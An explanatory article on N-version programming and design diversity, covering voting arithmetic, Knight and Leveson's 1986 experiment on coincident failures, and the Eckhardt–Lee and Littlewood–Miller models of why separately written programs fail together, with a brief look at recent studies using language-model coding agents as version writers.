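# N-version programming and shared faults among human and AI programmers

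## What is N-version programming, and what does it promise?

N-version programming is a method for keeping a computer system working correctly when its software contains mistakes. Several programmers or teams each write a complete program from the same specification, without consulting one another. The programs run on the same inputs, and a component called a voter compares their outputs and passes on the most common answer. Each program is called a version, and N is the number of versions, usually three. If people who work separately make different mistakes, the other versions will usually outvote one that goes wrong.

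Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA described the method in a 1978 paper. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway interlocking, reactor protection and Airbus flight controls among the early uses of diverse software. The value of extra versions depends on how often versions fail on the same input, because a voter cannot recover the right answer when most of them get it wrong.

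### From triplicated circuits to triplicated programs

N-version programming comes from a hardware technique called triple modular redundancy, in which three identical modules receive the same signal and a voting circuit outputs whatever value at least two of them produce. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out the mathematics of the technique for computers in space and military equipment. They credited the idea to John von Neumann, who called the voter a "majority organ". They were concerned with components that fail permanently in service. Identical copies are enough to protect against such failures, because a burnt-out part in one module leaves the other two intact.

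*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that programs do not wear out, so software failures always come from design faults, which are present from the day someone writes or changes the program. A program that fails on a given input will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. Three copies of one program therefore fail together, and the voter passes on a unanimous wrong answer. Redundancy against design faults needs different code, which Chen and Avizienis proposed to get from different programmers. Littlewood and colleagues trace the idea to Charles Babbage, who recommended using two computers at a time when computers were people who did calculations.

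Chen and Avizienis's trial was small. Knight and Leveson summarise it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). Chen obtained 16 programs, kept four, and added three that the trial's authors had written. All seven were in PL/I and ran on 32 inputs. Units of three versions failed at an average rate of 0.10, and the study did not test whether the versions failed independently. It showed that one could build and run such a system but gave very little evidence of how reliable the system would be.

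An N-version project starts from one requirements document. The teams are not allowed to talk to each other, so they send questions to a coordinator, who broadcasts any correction of the specification to all of them. This can be a lot of work. Bishop reports that teams in one NASA experiment asked an average of 150 questions each. The specification must also fix the points at which the voter will compare results, because otherwise the versions' outputs can't be matched up. The coordinator can leave the teams free and rely on the natural variation between people, or can require the versions to differ in a chosen respect, such as language, algorithm or author. Engineers call the second policy forced diversity. The wider practice of deliberately building redundant channels with different hardware, software or teams is called dissimilar redundancy or design diversity.

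The word "independent" causes trouble in this literature because it has two meanings. Teams are independent when they work apart. Versions have failure independence, which is statistical, when the chance that two of them fail together equals the product of their separate chances of failing. A manager can keep teams apart by putting them in separate buildings, but failure independence does not follow from that, and nobody can impose it.

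### Faults, failures and failing together

A fault is a defect in a program or specification, while a failure is a wrong or missing output on a particular input. A program can have many faults and rarely fail, because a fault causes no failure until an input triggers it. The number of faults is therefore a poor guide to reliability. Littlewood and colleagues cite Adams's 1984 study of large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults found would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years.

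The distinction also explains how a deterministic program can have a probability of failure. The program's response to each input is fixed, but nobody knows which inputs will arrive. Its failure probability is the chance that it mishandles the next input, drawn from the mix that occurs in real use. Because that mix can differ between installations, the same program may be reliable in one and unreliable in another.

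A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, even if their outputs and faults differ. Suppose a program must average a list of sensor readings, and the list is empty. One version divides by zero and crashes, while another returns the previous list's average. Their faults and outputs have little in common, but neither version gives a correct answer. Knight and Leveson made this point against critics who had counted identical faults and inferred from their rarity that voting would work. A voter compares outputs, and a count of faults does not measure how often outputs are wrong together.

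A common-mode failure is the failure of several redundant channels from one shared cause. The term describes the cause, whereas "coincident" describes only the timing, and it applies outside software too. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In software an ambiguous sentence in the specification can play the part of the vibration. (Knight and Leveson themselves use "common mode failure" more narrowly, for identical wrong outputs on the same input.)

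### The arithmetic of voting

Take three versions whose majority output the system uses: a three-version unit. Suppose that each version fails on a fraction p of inputs, that their failures are independent, and that the voter never fails. The unit fails when at least two versions fail. There are three ways to pick two versions that fail while the third works, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way for all three to fail, with probability p³. The total is

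3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.001 this gives 0.000003 − 0.000000002 = 0.000002998. A single version fails on a thousand inputs in every million and the three-version unit on about three, so the unit's failure rate is more than 300 times lower. Lyons and Vanderkulk had derived the same expression for hardware, where a triple of modules works with probability 3R² − 2R³ if each module works with probability R. They also pointed out that the triple is no better than a single module when p is one half, and worse when p is above one half.

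Adding versions lowers the failure probability further. A five-version unit fails when at least three versions fail, and for small p the probability of this is close to 10p³, or about one in a hundred million when p = 0.001. Knight and Leveson describe the failure probability of an N-version system as roughly proportional to the Nth power of p. This is right for a system that fails only when every version does, but under majority voting the power is only two for three versions and three for five.

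These calculations count the unit as failed whenever a majority of its versions fail, even if they fail in different ways and the voter finds no majority. Mark Joseph, a defender of the method, objected that such a system gives a wrong result only when the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that, by the standard engineering definition, a program has also failed if it produces no output when someone needs it. They added that, on Joseph's view, any program would be perfectly reliable if it aborted on every run.

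Joseph's objection is stronger for systems that can stop safely. Their designers often use two versions instead of three. A 1-out-of-2 system is a pair of versions that fails only when both fail on the same input. For example, a reactor may have two programs, either of which can shut it down. If the versions fail independently, the pair fails with probability p², or one input in a million for p = 0.001, which is a third of the rate for three versions. Swedish State Railways used paired programs around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the two gave different results. The drawback is more frequent interruptions. With p = 0.001, at least one version of the pair goes wrong on nearly 2,000 inputs in every million, and each of those may stop the trains. A three-version system would keep running through almost all of them, which is why aircraft in flight and other systems with no safe way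 to stop need something closer to the three-version design.

Avizienis contrasts N-version software with recovery blocks, the other classic way of using several programs. Recovery blocks run one version at a time and switch to another when the output fails an acceptance test. N-version software instead uses a general decision procedure that checks for agreement among the versions.

All these figures are sensitive to the assumption that the versions fail independently. If each version still fails on a thousand inputs per million, but ten of those inputs (1 per cent) make all three versions fail, the unit fails on those ten and on about three others. That is more than four times the failure rate the formula predicts. The unit is still far more reliable than a single version, but the ten shared inputs account for about three-quarters of its remaining failures, and improving the voter would not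 remove any of those.

### What proponents hoped to gain

Proponents of N-version programming hoped it would make software more reliable than any single program could be, and make testing cheaper. Testing a program requires an oracle, something that decides what the correct output is, and for complicated real-time software a person may have to work out each answer by hand. Proponents argued that with two versions, one could run both on many inputs, accept every output on which they agreed and investigate only the disagreements, a procedure called back-to-back testing. Avizienis went further in 1984 and suggested that by combining versions that had not gone through verification and validation at all, "we may be able to decrease cost while increasing reliability".

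The third claim followed easily from this: the individual versions could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper records a suggestion that elaborate development procedures would become unnecessary and that one could buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

N-version programming promises high reliability with far less testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident that a program fails on no more than one demand in a thousand, a tester must see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. The number rises proportionally for stricter limits, to 46,000 for one failure in ten thousand demands and about 1.5 million for three in a million. Three versions, each tested to one in a thousand, would need fewer than 14,000 demands in total, and the voting formula would then give a combined rate of three failures per million.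 But the tests would show only that each version is moderately good. The rest of the claimed reliability comes from assuming that the versions fail independently, which testing them one by one cannot check.

Avizienis presented that assumption as unproven. His "fundamental conjecture" was that programmers working separately would be unlikely to make similar errors at the same points. Knight and Leveson objected that "low probability" is too vague to test. They tested statistical independence instead, because it is precise and some practitioners were already assuming it in their calculations. Their 1986 experiment rejected it.

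Coding costs rise with N. The specification is written only once, but it must be more exact than usual because any ambiguity can make the versions disagree. Littlewood and colleagues think it reasonable to believe that diversity has helped in the safety-critical systems that use it, but they find too little public data to tell whether spending the same money in other ways would have helped more. A 2009 blog post, *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, reports that the engineer Lui Sha compared three implementations that vote on the output with a single implementation given the whole budget, and found the single one almost always better, even if the faults of the three are uncorrelated.

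Language models have reopened the question by making extra versions cheap. *Galapagos* (2024) introduced a system that uses them to write variants of a program, with formal proof that the variants are equivalent, as a defence against compiler errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave a single specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Coding agents are language models inside software that lets them write, run and revise code. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) requested up to 2,000 programs from each of their models, a scale no one could afford with human teams. But in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) observe that choices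 of model, language and prompt have replaced the separate teams of the original method. Two models from rival companies may have learned from much the same text, so they may lack the independence that the voting formula assumes. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and overlapping model lineages among the main confounders in their experiment. Pairing a model with a person does not guarantee independence either, since, as Almeida and colleagues acknowledge, the models learned from large collections of human-written code.

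## What did Knight and Leveson do, and what did they find?

Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, designed their 1986 experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Earlier experimenters had either assumed that they do or noticed shared errors in studies that could not support a statistical conclusion. Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs written to one specification, nine by students in Virginia and eighteen by students in Irvine, and ran them all on the same million inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the number would have been about 127.

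### The launch interceptor problem

The students wrote a Pascal procedure for a hypothetical anti-missile system. The procedure receives between 2 and 100 radar echoes, each a point on a plane, and parameters such as lengths, radii and areas. It must use these to decide whether to unlock the button that launches an interceptor.

The program begins by checking 15 "launch interceptor conditions". The first is true if some two consecutive points are further apart than a given length. The second is true if some three consecutive points cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the third if some three consecutive points form an angle that differs from a straight line by more than a given amount. Many of the rest are variations on these, for instance with a fixed number of other points between the ones being tested.

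The procedure then combines the answers two at a time. An input matrix specifies whether each pair of conditions requires both to be true, requires at least one to be true, or does not matter, and the results fill a 15-by-15 array. Next, the procedure reduces each row to a single value, which is true if every entry in the row is true or if the input marks that row as irrelevant. It unlocks the button only if all 15 values are true.

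Knight and Leveson counted 241 true-or-false results for each input: 225 in the array, 15 in a vector and the launch decision. Only the launch decision would matter in service, but they recorded a failure if any of the 241 results was wrong or if the program crashed. A version could therefore fail by their definition while making the right launch decision.

The Research Triangle Institute had already used the problem in a study with three versions and found ambiguities in its specification. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to avoid these, which gave them some reason to think that unclear wording would not cause shared errors. They also removed all guidance about algorithms so that the students' programs could differ as much as possible. Ron and colleagues gave this same specification to coding agents in 2026.

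### Writing and testing the programs

Twenty-six of the 27 programmers returned a questionnaire. Fourteen were working towards a bachelor's degree, eight towards a master's and four towards a doctorate. Most had worked in computing for only a few months, though experience ranged from none to more than ten years. They logged an average of about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing the program and 27 debugging it.

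The students all wrote in Pascal, using the compiler available on their campus, and could choose their own development methods. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. They could consult textbooks and mathematicians, since two companies writing versions of the same program might also use the same reference works. They sent questions about the specification by email.

The earlier study had false alarms. Two correct programs can do the same calculation in a different order and get slightly different results, which a voter may count as a disagreement. Knight and Leveson therefore supplied a function that compares two numbers to six significant digits and told the students to use it for every comparison of real numbers.

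Each student received 15 sample inputs with the right answers. The finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases, with a different 200 for each program. If the cases had been the same for everyone, the students would have repaired any shared fault they exposed, removing some of the faults the experiment was meant to study. Faulty programs could still pass the test. A program that fails once in a thousand inputs has a better than 80 per cent chance of passing 200 of them, and even the worst program in the collection, which later failed on almost 1 per cent of inputs, had about one chance in seven.

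Knight and Leveson write in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the million inputs followed a mix that Boeing engineers considered realistic. Fifteen computers ran them on and off from May to September 1984. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a system in service would take about twenty years to encounter a million.

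The experiment produced 27 million sets of answers, too many to check by hand, so the experimenters used a twenty-eighth program, the "gold" program, as their oracle. It came from the Research Triangle Institute and had already run on several million test cases. The experimenters translated it from FORTRAN into Pascal, and reviewers in Virginia went through the translation in detail. If the gold program had contained a fault of its own, all 27 versions would have appeared to fail at once on some inputs, but no input made more than eight of them fail. A fault common to all 28 programs would have gone unnoticed, but it would have meant even more shared failure than the experiment recorded.

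### How often the versions failed

The programs were reliable. Six of the 27 never failed in a million runs, and the other 21 were right more than 99 per cent of the time. Only four failed on more than one input in a thousand. The worst, version 22, failed 9,656 times, about half of all the failures in the experiment. When Knight and Leveson asked the students to estimate the reliability of their own programs, the answers ran from 75 to 100 per cent, and most of the programs did better than the students had estimated.

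The table gives the number of inputs on which several versions failed together. The expected figures are what the versions' individual failure rates would produce if the versions failed independently.

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | about 126 |
| 3 | 343 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 242 | below 0.01 |
| 5 | 73 | below 0.01 |
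| 6 | 32 | below 0.01 |
| 7 | 12 | below 0.01 |
| 8 | 2 | below 0.01 |

The excess is modest in the first row and far larger in the rows below. If the versions had failed independently, probably no input would have caused three or more of them to fail, but in the experiment 704 inputs did.

Knight and Leveson counted how often each Virginia version failed on the same inputs as each Irvine version. They found many shared failures between the two campuses, so attending the same lectures can't fully explain why versions failed together. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs. Professional experience didn't prevent shared faults either. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet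 Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that other programs also contained.

### The statistical test

To decide whether 1,255 coincident failures could be chance, Knight and Leveson first worked out how many to expect. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the failure rates of the 27 versions. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

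With the observed rates this comes to about 0.98117. The probability that exactly one version fails is the sum of 27 terms, one for each version that might be the one to fail. Each term is P₀ with one factor changed, so that the failing version contributes pᵢ instead of 1 − pᵢ:

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

This is about 0.01871. Whatever remains is the probability that two or more versions fail:

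P = 1 − P₀ − P₁ ≈ 0.000127.

Over n = 1,000,000 inputs, the expected number of coincident failures is nP, or about 127. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the same figure.

Chance alone would make the count vary around 127. Under independence the number of coincident failures, K, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a long series of tosses of a very lopsided coin. Its standard deviation is the square root of nP(1 − P), here about 11. The test statistic is the distance between the observed and the expected count, measured in standard deviations:

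z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

A z above 2.33 is enough to reject the hypothesis at the 99 per cent level, so a count of about 155 would have been enough. Knight and Leveson's count was K = 1,255, which gave z = 100.51. They approximated the binomial distribution with a normal distribution, which becomes unreliable when probabilities are close to zero, but Shape of Code notes that z is too far above the threshold for this to matter.

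The model Knight and Leveson rejected assumes that each version has the same chance of failing on every input and that the versions fail independently. They defended the first assumption on the ground that the inputs were random and nobody knew beforehand where the faults lay, so they attributed the rejection to the second. The test covers the 27 versions as a group and does not establish that any particular pair is dependent. The size of z also does not measure how much harm the dependence does, because with a million inputs even a mild tendency to fail together would have produced a decisive z.

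Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independence does not hold for this problem, and wrote that they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They said that N-version programming might still work, and that a designer might reach the required reliability with more versions if the calculation allowed for coincident failures. When critics attacked their programmers and methods, they restated their practical advice, which was to hold off on using the technique in crucial systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence.

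### The faults behind the failures

The test used only the programs' outputs. Afterwards the experimenters traced the failures to the code and found 45 faults. Version 26 had seven of them and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three and failed more than ten times as often.

Some faults were ordinary slips. One programmer called a function on three points and gave it the wrong coordinate for the second, writing y[i] instead of y[j]. This caused only 1,297 failures in a million runs, probably in part because most of the conditions are true if any one group of points qualifies, so a miscalculation about one group often leaves the answer unchanged. Another programmer forgot to assign a result on one path through a function, which then returned whatever was in memory, so whether the fault did any harm depended on the computer and on when the program ran. It caused 607 failures.

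About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these were usually more obscure. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near a straight angle, and the supplied function compared only six significant digits. For example, an angle of 3.14109 radians is smaller than π (3.14159) at that precision. But its cosine, −0.9999999, equals the cosine of π to six digits, so a program that compares cosines will treat the two angles as equal. This fault made each of the four versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but Knight and Leveson counted only eight occasions when they failed together because of it.

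A mistake in geometry caused more joint failures. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by taking one as the vertex and measuring the angle it forms with the other two. The points are in line if the angle is zero, with the vertex at one end, or 180 degrees, with the vertex in the middle. More than one programmer handled only one of these cases. The omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another because the surrounding algorithms were different, but the first version failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor grasp of geometry, and did not think the specification was to blame for it or for any of the other shared faults.

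In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed all the failures and found that different programmers had sometimes made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, versions failed on the same inputs even though their errors seemed unrelated. Some of these faults were in entirely different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson say this puzzled the experimenters until they realised that the connection lay in what the programs had to compute for those inputs, not in the faulty lines.

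Suppose one programmer's routine for fitting a circle around three points fails when the points lie exactly in line, while another programmer's circle routine is sound but her angle routine fails on the same points. Both programs fail on this input because points in line are an awkward case for several parts of the calculation. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that the input space contains such special cases, and that minor changes in how the students worked would have done little to reduce the faults responsible.

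The special cases that trigger a fault can make up a very small part of the possible inputs. In *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, Knight (1987) reported work with Paul Ammann that mapped the inputs triggering two faults from these programs. They held most of the input fixed, varied two coordinates and marked every point where the program failed. The failures formed solid patches with clear edges, and at the resolution they used, the program failed everywhere inside a patch. One patch was about forty billion times larger in area than the other. A random test would almost never hit the smaller patch if coordinates could take any value. In the experiment, however, the coordinates ran from −40 to 40 and the test program rounded them to the nearest 0.1, which makes exact coincidences, such as three points in line, much more common. Radar data with finer readings might have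 produced fewer failures of this kind.

Knight and Leveson considered two possible explanations for why so many of the surviving faults were shared. Programmers may tend to make the same mistakes. Compilers and testing may also catch unusual slips first, leaving misconceptions that many people share. If the second explanation is right, careful debugging would improve each program but increase the proportion of its remaining faults that also appear in other programs.

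### How much did voting help?

To see directly how well voting works, one has to look at three-version units rather than the 1,255 coincident failures, since no one would build a system out of 27 versions. Knight and Leveson later reported that a single version failed on average on 0.0007 of inputs, or about 700 in a million, and a three-version unit on 0.00004, or about 40 in a million. If three versions each failed independently at a rate of 0.0007, the voting formula 3p² − 2p³ would give the unit a failure rate of about 0.0000015, or one or two in a million.

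Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, worked out the averages more precisely, using every unit of three that the 27 versions could form. They arrived at 698 failures per million for one version and 37 for three. Voting therefore made the system 19 times more reliable, a gain that many engineers would be glad to have. The formula had promised an improvement of more than 450 times. (The versions were not in fact equally reliable, and with their actual rates independence would have meant about 1.1 failures per million, so the shortfall was slightly worse than the simple formula suggests.)

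Most of the 37 come from the lower rows of the table. The 27 versions can form 2,925 different three-version units. When only two versions fail on an input, the 25 units that contain both of them fail. When four versions fail, 142 units fail, and when eight versions fail, 588 units do, a fifth of the total. Inputs on which three or more versions failed account for about 87 per cent of all the failures of three-version units. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been almost no such inputs.

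Following a suggestion from the critics, Knight and Leveson repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 values that a version produces, instead of comparing whole sets of answers. This could have helped when two versions both failed but were wrong about different values. A voter that compares whole sets finds no majority in that case, but one that takes each value separately might recover every correct answer. The results were identical, which suggests that versions that failed together were usually wrong about at least one of the same values.

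Individual units also varied widely around the average. Versions 3 and 20 failed together on 325 inputs, so any unit containing both would have failed at least 325 times. If the third member was version 8, which failed 323 times on its own, the unit would have been slightly less reliable than version 8 alone. Eight of the 27 versions, including the six that never failed, did better alone than the average unit of three. But a buyer could not have identified those eight from 200 acceptance cases. That took a million inputs and a trusted program to check the answers.

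Littlewood and colleagues also simulated better programmers by removing the worst versions from the pool. Without version 22, the average failure rate of a single version fell by half, to 354 per million, but the rate for three versions voting together fell only from 37 to 32. Voting therefore improved reliability by a factor of 11 instead of 19. The factor was 7 with the worst four versions removed and 59 with the worst ten removed, although by then the average three-version unit failed only about once in a million inputs, so the estimate rested on very few failures. An engineer could not have predicted how much voting would help from the reliability of the individual versions alone.

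## Why do programs written separately fail on the same inputs?

Programs written separately fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder to handle than others. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so another programmer is more likely than usual to have got it wrong too. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this mathematically and shows that when inputs vary in difficulty, even programs written in complete isolation do not fail independently.

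### Drawing a program at random

Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as a random draw from the many programs that a pool of programmers could write, given a specification and a set of methods. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. If a thousand teams each wrote a program and fifty of the programs failed on x, θ(x) would be about 0.05. Each program either always fails on x or never does, so the probability reflects uncertainty about which program a team will write.

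Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a process that can produce only four programs for a system that receives five inputs. The percentages show how often each input occurs.

| Program | Probability | x₁ (99%) | x₂ (0.1%) | x₃ (0.4%) | x₄ (0.45%) | x₅ (0.05%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | works | fails | works | fails | works |
| 2 | 0.2 | works | works | fails | fails | works |
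| 3 | 0.4 | works | works | fails | fails | works |
| 4 | 0.3 | works | works | works | works | fails |
| Difficulty θ | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The difficulty of x₃ is 0.6 because Programs 2 and 3 fail on it, and the process produces one of them with probability 0.2 + 0.4. Averaged over the five inputs, a single program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0058², or about 0.00003. The actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times as high.

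### Why the failures coincide

Suppose two teams work in complete isolation and draw from the same process. On a particular input x, each team's program fails with probability θ(x). Neither team affects the other, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, in the proportions in which they occur in use, gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E stands for the average over inputs. E[θ] is the failure probability of a single program, so two programs that failed independently would both fail with probability (E[θ])². The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that can occur are equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

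A small amount of variation can have a large effect. Let θ be 0.0001 on 99 per cent of inputs and 0.05 on the other 1 per cent. Then

E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000599,

E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.05² ≈ 0.000025.

A single program fails on about 600 inputs in a million, and both programs in a pair fail on 25. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.36 in a million, so real pairs fail together about 70 times as often. A second program is still worth having because it cuts failures by a factor of 24, but with independent failures the factor would be about 1,700.

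The hard inputs account for 1 per cent of use but about 83 per cent of a single program's failures. If one program fails, the input is therefore probably hard, and the other program's chance of failing rises from 0.0006 to about 0.042. This can happen even if the two programs have no fault in common. On the hard inputs, 95 per cent of programs still give the right answer.

This argument also applies outside software. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) reports that an engineer named Hughes reached a similar result for hardware in 1987, apparently without knowing of Eckhardt and Lee's work. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well. Littlewood's software example is an aircraft landing in severe wind shear, which is harder to program for than level flight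 in good weather.

Knight and Leveson had rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but kept the assumption that a version is equally likely to fail on every input. Eckhardt and Lee proved that programs drawn separately from one process fail independently if and only if this second assumption holds, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

Writing better programs does not remove the effect. If a better process halved θ on every input, single programs would fail half as often and pairs a quarter as often, but pairs would still fail 70 times as often as independence predicts. If debugging removed every failure on the easy inputs but none on the hard ones, that ratio would rise to 100. Knight and Leveson had suggested something similar, that testing catches unusual slips before common misconceptions.

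### Adding more versions

Eckhardt and Lee had no data from which to estimate θ, so they made up distributions they considered reasonable. In one of them, about 99 per cent of inputs have a difficulty of zero, the rest range from 0.01 to 0.10, and a single program fails on about two inputs in ten thousand. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail on fewer than one input in a billion, which is less than 1/100,000 as often as a single program. In the model, five versions fail about a hundredth as often as a single program, and it takes seventeen to get below one failure in a billion.

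Adding versions can even make a system less reliable. If more than half of all possible programs fail on some input, then the more versions vote on it, the more likely the majority is to be wrong. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented cases, systems with more than seven versions were less reliable than a system with seven, though still better than a single program. They proved that majority voting is on average at least as good as a single version if no input makes more than half of all possible programs fail. Knight and Leveson's programs seem to have been well within this limit, since no input made more than eight of the 27 fail.

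### Two processes instead of one

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to forced diversity, where the teams have to work in different ways. They gave each process its own difficulty function, θ_A for process A and θ_B for process B. The probability that a program from A and a program from B both fail is

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

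The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two different processes could produce pairs that fail together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose process B is as reliable as process A in the earlier example, but a different 1 per cent of inputs is hard for it. On 98 per cent of inputs both difficulties are 0.0001. On the other 2 per cent one is 0.05 and the other 0.0001. This gives

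E[θ_A θ_B] = 0.98 × 0.0001² + 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00000011.

Both programs in the pair fail on about 0.11 inputs in a million, which is 0.3 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Two programs from process A would fail together more than 200 times as often as this pair.

Forced diversity can help even when the covariance is positive. The square of a number is never negative, so the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² is at least zero. Multiplying this out gives

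E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

The versions in a mixed pair fail together no more often than the average for an A–A pair and a B–B pair. If a manager has no reason to think that one process would give better pairs than the other, it is best to use both. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, proved that this remains true when the teams are not fully isolated. Littlewood and Miller also showed that if a system fails only when all its versions fail, it is best, all else being equal, to divide the versions as evenly as possible among the available processes. With five versions and three processes, AABBC is better than AAABC.

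The condition that the processes are equally good matters. In the running example, if B's programs fail with probability 0.1 on the inputs that are hard for A, an A–B pair will fail together more often than an A–A pair, even if B does worst on different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that the two best individual processes may not make the best pair, because two slightly worse ones whose failures overlap less could be more reliable together.

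The guarantee doesn't extend to majority voting. Suppose three classes of input, P, Q and R, each make up 1 per cent of use. Programs from process A always fail on P and Q, programs from B on Q and R, and programs from C on P and R, so every program fails on 2 per cent of inputs. If one program from each process votes, two of the three fail on every input in P, Q and R, and the majority is wrong on 3 per cent of inputs, compared with 2 per cent for three identical copies of a program from A.

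### When negative covariance is plausible

Negative covariance is plausible when two processes have opposite strengths. For example, one testing method might be good at finding mistakes in the handling of rare sensor failures, and another at finding mistakes in routine arithmetic. Salako and Strigini suggest letting the teams choose their own algorithms, as long as the algorithms differ, in the hope that they will not share weak points.

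Bishop describes a mechanism that produced negatively correlated failures in practice. Researchers took early versions of some reactor protection programs and switched individual faults on and off to measure how often each pair of faults caused failures together. In some pairs, the fault in one program could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the fault in the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two could never cause failures on the same input. Other pairs in the same programs caused failures together far more often than chance would predict.

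These were measurements of particular faults, and the designers had not planned the effect. Littlewood and Miller looked for correlation between whole development methods in two sets of experimental data. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the correlation was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for an experiment in which researchers had planted errors. They call the negative case rather contrived, and note that finding it required 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, which is more than any real project has.

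A small overlap cancels the benefit. In the running example, the A–B pair fails together less often than it would under independence only if fewer than 1 per cent of A's hard inputs are also hard for B. At exactly 1 per cent, the covariance is zero. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the pair fails together 35 times as often as it would under independence. An engineer would need very detailed knowledge of both processes to rule out an overlap of 1 per cent, so Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application.

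### What makes an input hard

The difficulty function, θ, measures how often programs fail on an input, but not why they fail. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is Design Diversity Essential / Effective / Practical for Critical Systems?* (2023) lists the intrinsic difficulty of the problem, cultural factors and common specifications as separate obstacles to independence. All three raise θ but need different remedies.

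Some inputs are hard because of the problem itself. Points in a straight line were awkward for several parts of the launch interceptor calculation, whoever wrote the program. Bishop gives a less obvious example, which he calls error masking. If a program combines several conditions with a logical OR, a fault that makes one condition wrongly true has no visible effect when another condition is correctly true. Better programmers would make fewer errors, but masking would still occur. If the correct result of the OR is false on only 1 per cent of inputs, such faults in two versions can cause visible failures only on that 1 per cent. The failures will then coincide about 100 times as often as independence predicts, even if the underlying errors are independent. The launch interceptor problem contains many such ORs, and Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case for this effect.

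Other inputs are hard because the programmers have learned the same things. Salako and Strigini mention developers who went to similar schools or use the same reference books and therefore have the same blind spots. A team with different training might find the same inputs easy. Forced diversity can help most here, but only if the manager can find people or methods that differ in the relevant respect. For example, using different programming languages will not help teams that misremember the same piece of geometry.

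An error in the specification affects every team that follows it. If the document gives the wrong rule for some input, even the most careful programmers will implement the wrong rule. θ will then be close to one, so adding versions will only make the wrong majority larger.

Specifications also change during a project, which breaks an assumption of both models. Eckhardt and Lee, and Littlewood and Miller after them, assume that once the input is fixed, one team's success or failure gives no information about the other's. Salako and Strigini dropped this assumption and considered "common influences", chance events that affect both teams, such as a coordinator's reply to a question. They found that the probability of joint failure gains a third term:

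P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) + the average, over inputs, of the covariance that the common influences create.

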